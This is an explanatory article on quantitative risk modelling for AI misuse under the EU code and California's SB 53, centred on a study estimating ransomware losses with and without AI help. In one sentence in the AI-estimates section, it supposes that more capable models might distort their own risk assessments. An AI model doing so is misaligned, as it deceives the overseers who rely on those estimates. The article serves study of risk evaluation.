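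Measure 3.3 of the code, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts disagree about what they are. This has mattered more since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the law behind the code.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a fixed threshold for harm instead. Jackson and colleagues summarise its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish their assessments of these risks and their plans to reduce them. An event costing $2 billion exceeds the threshold whether its yearly chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, although the expected loss is $200 million a year in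 the first case and $2,000 in the second. The European code requires developers to judge that difference, so they need some way to estimate it.

### From ransomware gangs to a yearly loss

The most detailed attempt so far comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Their fullest example is ransomware aimed at companies with 75 to 250 employees. The yearly loss is

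$$N \times A \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of criminal groups, $A$ the attacks each attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attack succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help.

- They assumed that about 700 gangs and individuals carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and that 200 of these are skilled groups of about ten people. They then kept the share that attack companies of this size (40 per cent), both steal and encrypt data (40 per cent), and break in through a flaw in an internet-facing system (29 per cent). That leaves about 10 groups.
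- The time an attack takes suggests that a group could attempt 150 a year. Past successes suggest 350, and the income a gang needs to keep going suggests 400. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to the first figure.
- An attack has to get through nine steps that can fail. The chance is 60 per cent for breaking in, 50 per cent for running malicious code, 70 per cent for gaining an administrator's powers, 65 per cent for spreading to other computers and 80 per cent for encrypting the files. Together these give about 11 per cent, and the other four steps reduce it to 6.4 per cent.
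- Recovery costs the victim about $650,000. Three victims in ten pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average ransom across all victims is $165,000. The total is about $0.8 million.

The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

As a check, the researchers multiplied the same average earnings by the 3,000 people they thought were in the business. This gave $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with a reported total of $813 million in 2024. The match is encouraging but loose, because the figure of 3,000 is an assumption.

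Readers can also find weak points in the calculation. The figure of 350 attempts came from an estimate that each group succeeds about 35 times a year, but the final numbers imply only about 13 successes. If 35 is right, the yearly loss is $280 million, nearly three times the published figure.

### What AI adds

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two collections of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task and all easier ones. Human experts did this only for the ransomware example. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did it for all nine kinds of attack, answering as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. The table gives some of the model's estimates of the most likely values for the ransomware example.

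| Factor | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |

Each of these changes is small, but they multiply, and the first four rows alone imply more than three times as many successful attacks in the last column as in the first. The last column is probably the better guide to the models of late 2026, since GPT-6 Astra has found flaws that nobody had reported. However, the study assumes that attackers can use a model without restrictions. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the chance that attackers can do so, once safeguards are good enough to make a difference.

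The AI of October 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine cases. The estimate fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, for two reasons. The imaginary experts thought that AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, a flaw in the method that removed some of the largest losses from the average.

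For the ransomware example, the AI model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total harm based on the humans' figures was in places more than ten times that based on the AI model's. The results for the other eight cases, which no human panel estimated, may therefore be too low. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to judge how dangerous AI models are is circular, and that more capable models might have reasons to distort the answer.

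### Where nine experts disagreed

The human estimates came from a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In each round, every expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each of the 50 combinations.

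They disagreed most about how many groups there would be, how often those groups would attack and how much damage they would do. This disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. They agreed more closely on the chance of success at each step, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Much of the experts' disagreement was about how criminals run their businesses, and a higher AI score on a hacking test would not resolve it. Some doubted that better hacking tools would create many new gangs, because the main obstacle is being accepted by a ransomware supplier. LockBit, once the leading supplier, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could instead use old ransomware code that is already public. The experts agreed that AI could save gangs time but disagreed about whether gangs would use that time for more attacks, which could attract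 the police. They also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

Some answers seemed unreliable. One expert gave a figure one-third of the starting estimate, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the rest of the group's did not reliably report more uncertainty. A few very high estimates pulled the mean total loss above the middle half of the results. A developer could report a much lower risk from the same nine experts by using the median instead.

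### Four ranges multiplied

The next table shows how uncertainty about each factor affects the total in the original calculation, without AI. The ranges for groups, attempts and damage come from the study. The range for the chance of success is hypothetical and runs from half the best guess to double it.

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group | 75 | 200 | 500 |
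| Chance of success | 3.2% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Damage per success | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Yearly loss | $0.8 million | $102 million | $4.9 billion |

The highest total is nearly 6,000 times the lowest, although no single factor varies by more than 40 times.

The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by the full amount, unless their errors have a common cause. Suppose each of four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the product of the factors is uncertain by a factor of about $3^{\sqrt{4}}$, or 9, in either direction. If all four are wrong by the full amount in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of $3^4$, or 81.

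It is doubtful that errors in estimating different factors are unrelated. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so someone who underestimates the first ability will tend to underestimate the second. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models still treat the factors as independent, because estimating the connection between each pair is laborious. Five factors have 10 pairs, and ten factors have 45.

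How much the width matters depends on the decision. Suppose one measure would halve the chance of a successful attack, and another, at the same price, would cut recovery costs by a third. Whichever column of the table is right, the first prevents 50 per cent of the loss and the second less than 30 per cent, so an official can choose between them without knowing the total. But the official cannot tell whether the first measure is worth buying at $20 million a year, because its benefit could be $0.4 million, $51 million or $2.4 billion.

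The same problem affects decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. If a developer will accept an expected loss of up to $1 billion a year, this risk is acceptable on the best guess but not on the high figure. The result then depends on the safety margin, which determines how far towards the high figure the developer has to look. Even in the high column, the losses would not meet the Californian definition, because they come from 2,560 separate attacks averaging $1.9 million each, none of them close to a $1 billion event.

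Rare disasters could change that. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that experts may not account for it properly when asked for an average. They suggest modelling the extreme cases separately, and think decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss. That probability would also fit the Californian law better than a yearly average does.

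### Separating imagination from pricing

The nine cases all resemble attacks that have already happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that the larger difficulty with AI is the harms nobody has thought of. When regulators assess a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what treating it involves, so the main question is how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a comparable list of known harms for advanced AI.

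One proposal divides the work between two groups. One group invents catastrophes and describes them in detail, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

Suppose analysts know of two possible catastrophes, one with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and a cost of $10 billion, the other with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $50 billion. The expected loss is $150 million a year. In the next round, someone thinks of a third, which the underwriters price at 1 in 500 and $200 billion. The expected loss rises to $550 million a year, though the world is no more dangerous than before. The process can also reassure people, since a $1 trillion disaster adds only $100,000 a year if the underwriters put its yearly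 chance at 1 in 10 million.

Keeping the jobs apart is sensible because Sunstein's work suggests that people who have just imagined a disaster vividly are likely to misjudge its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also use a mathematical model to argue that their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. That result depends on assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, and a model cannot show that underwriters would price AI disasters accurately.

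Their precedent is American terrorism insurance, where a federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from fictional attacks devised by officials. In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, their customers' lost business and the medical costs of workers in the area.

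The comparison helps more with costs than with probabilities. The request was only for the cost of an attack it described in detail. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in Atlanta, but it has no similar records for an AI system that helps someone design a weapon. The detail could also mislead an underwriter who has to give a probability. A bomb on that corner at that hour is very unlikely, as is any single terrorist plot, so the underwriter has to price all similar attacks together.

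### Lessons from reactors and aircraft

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a disaster in a complex machine by breaking it down into smaller failures. It combined event trees, like those in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, with fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of broken parts and human errors. The method suits a reactor because engineers can list most of its parts and the ways they fail. Jackson and colleagues say this isn't true of advanced AI, which people use for almost anything and which can fail in ways that hide the error. They describe a proposal to use guarantees against outcomes that society will not accept at any probability, and probability estimates for the rest.

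Murray and colleagues note that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods, partly by learning from failures. This is a reason for patience with a first attempt, but it is also a warning, because a forecast of AI catastrophes is meant to prevent the events that would test it. Flood modellers, by contrast, can compare their forecasts with flood records.

The 22 experts at the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues found no complete solution, but they suggested testing models in parts. For example, researchers could give AI to some novice hackers but not others, then compare the difference in results with what experts had predicted for that step. The laboratory trial with novices, in which AI made no clear difference, could serve the same purpose for biology.

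Aviation also offers a way to collect evidence. NASA runs a separate reporting system because companies hesitated to give safety information directly to their regulator. Workshop participants wanted a similar independent body for AI, with legal protection for people who report a danger in good faith. They also thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some liked the idea of a panel that compares many independent models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does, but they noted that governments have pressed the IPCC towards cautious conclusions. AI companies would have similar reasons to press for low estimates.

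The workshop left several other problems open.

- Nobody has a test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. If it covers only part of the danger, the total is a lower limit.
- Most models describe one attack against one fixed defence, so they go out of date as attackers, defenders and AI systems change.
- Hacking tests and similar benchmarks can show that an ability exists, but not how often people will use it or with what result.
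- Outsiders need enough detail to check a model, but publishing all of it could help attackers.

### Useful numbers or false precision?

Supporters of these models point out that capability thresholds specify when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much harm the safeguards prevent or whether they are sufficient. Murray and colleagues propose comparing the expected harm with and without a safeguard. They also argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. In their own study, for example, an argument about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" became one about whether gangs need a supplier's approval. But they advise against using their present figures for decisions, beyond rough comparisons such as which risks to tackle first.

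Some workshop participants objected that a more detailed model gives a false sense of accuracy when there is little evidence behind it. Carpenter and colleagues go further and say that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes, although they still want underwriters to estimate them for the outcomes people can imagine. The critics and the modelers overlap, since Malcolm Murray, the lead author of the cyber study, also helped write the workshop paper. Someone who trusts none of the estimates could instead use capability thresholds with wide margins, or measures that would help in many emergencies.

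Attackers who adapt are a harder problem, which also came up in the dispute over the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. One of the cyber study's estimates assumed that a gang wants about one ransom a month. If one attack in ten succeeds and three victims in ten pay, the gang needs 400 attempts a year. By the same reasoning, a defence that halved the chance of success would lead the gang to make 800 attempts and would prevent nothing. In practice the gang would run out of time well before reaching 800, so the defence would do some good, but less than a model with a fixed number of attempts predicts. The study also leaves out improvements in defence, and this omission biases its estimates in the other direction.

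Jackson and colleagues think that the quality of evidence a risk model needs depends on its use. Ranking protective measures may require only a rough or partial estimate. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires an upper limit on the risk, but a risk model that covers only a few scenarios gives a lower limit. Today's risk models are therefore least suited to the acceptance decision in the European code. A developer could reasonably use them to reject an AI model whose estimated harm is already too high, but a low estimate is weak grounds for accepting one.

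Evidence could settle some of this dispute.

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does AI help attackers at a particular step? | Trials with and without AI, though nobody can run one with a state's best spies |
| Are there more gangs, making more attempts? | Better reporting, including of attacks that fail |
| Do attackers work around a new defence? | Attack records from before and after it spreads |
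| Is the worst scenario missing from the list? | Someone thinking of it can show that the list was incomplete, but nothing can show that it is complete |
| How much risk is acceptable? | A political decision, which evidence can inform but not make |

Comparing the totals with what happens later would be a poor test, because almost any outcome would fit. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware example ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The separate steps are easier to prove wrong. If the model's estimate of the chance of breaking in with AI is 66 per cent and a realistic trial finds 30 per cent, the researchers will know which number to change.
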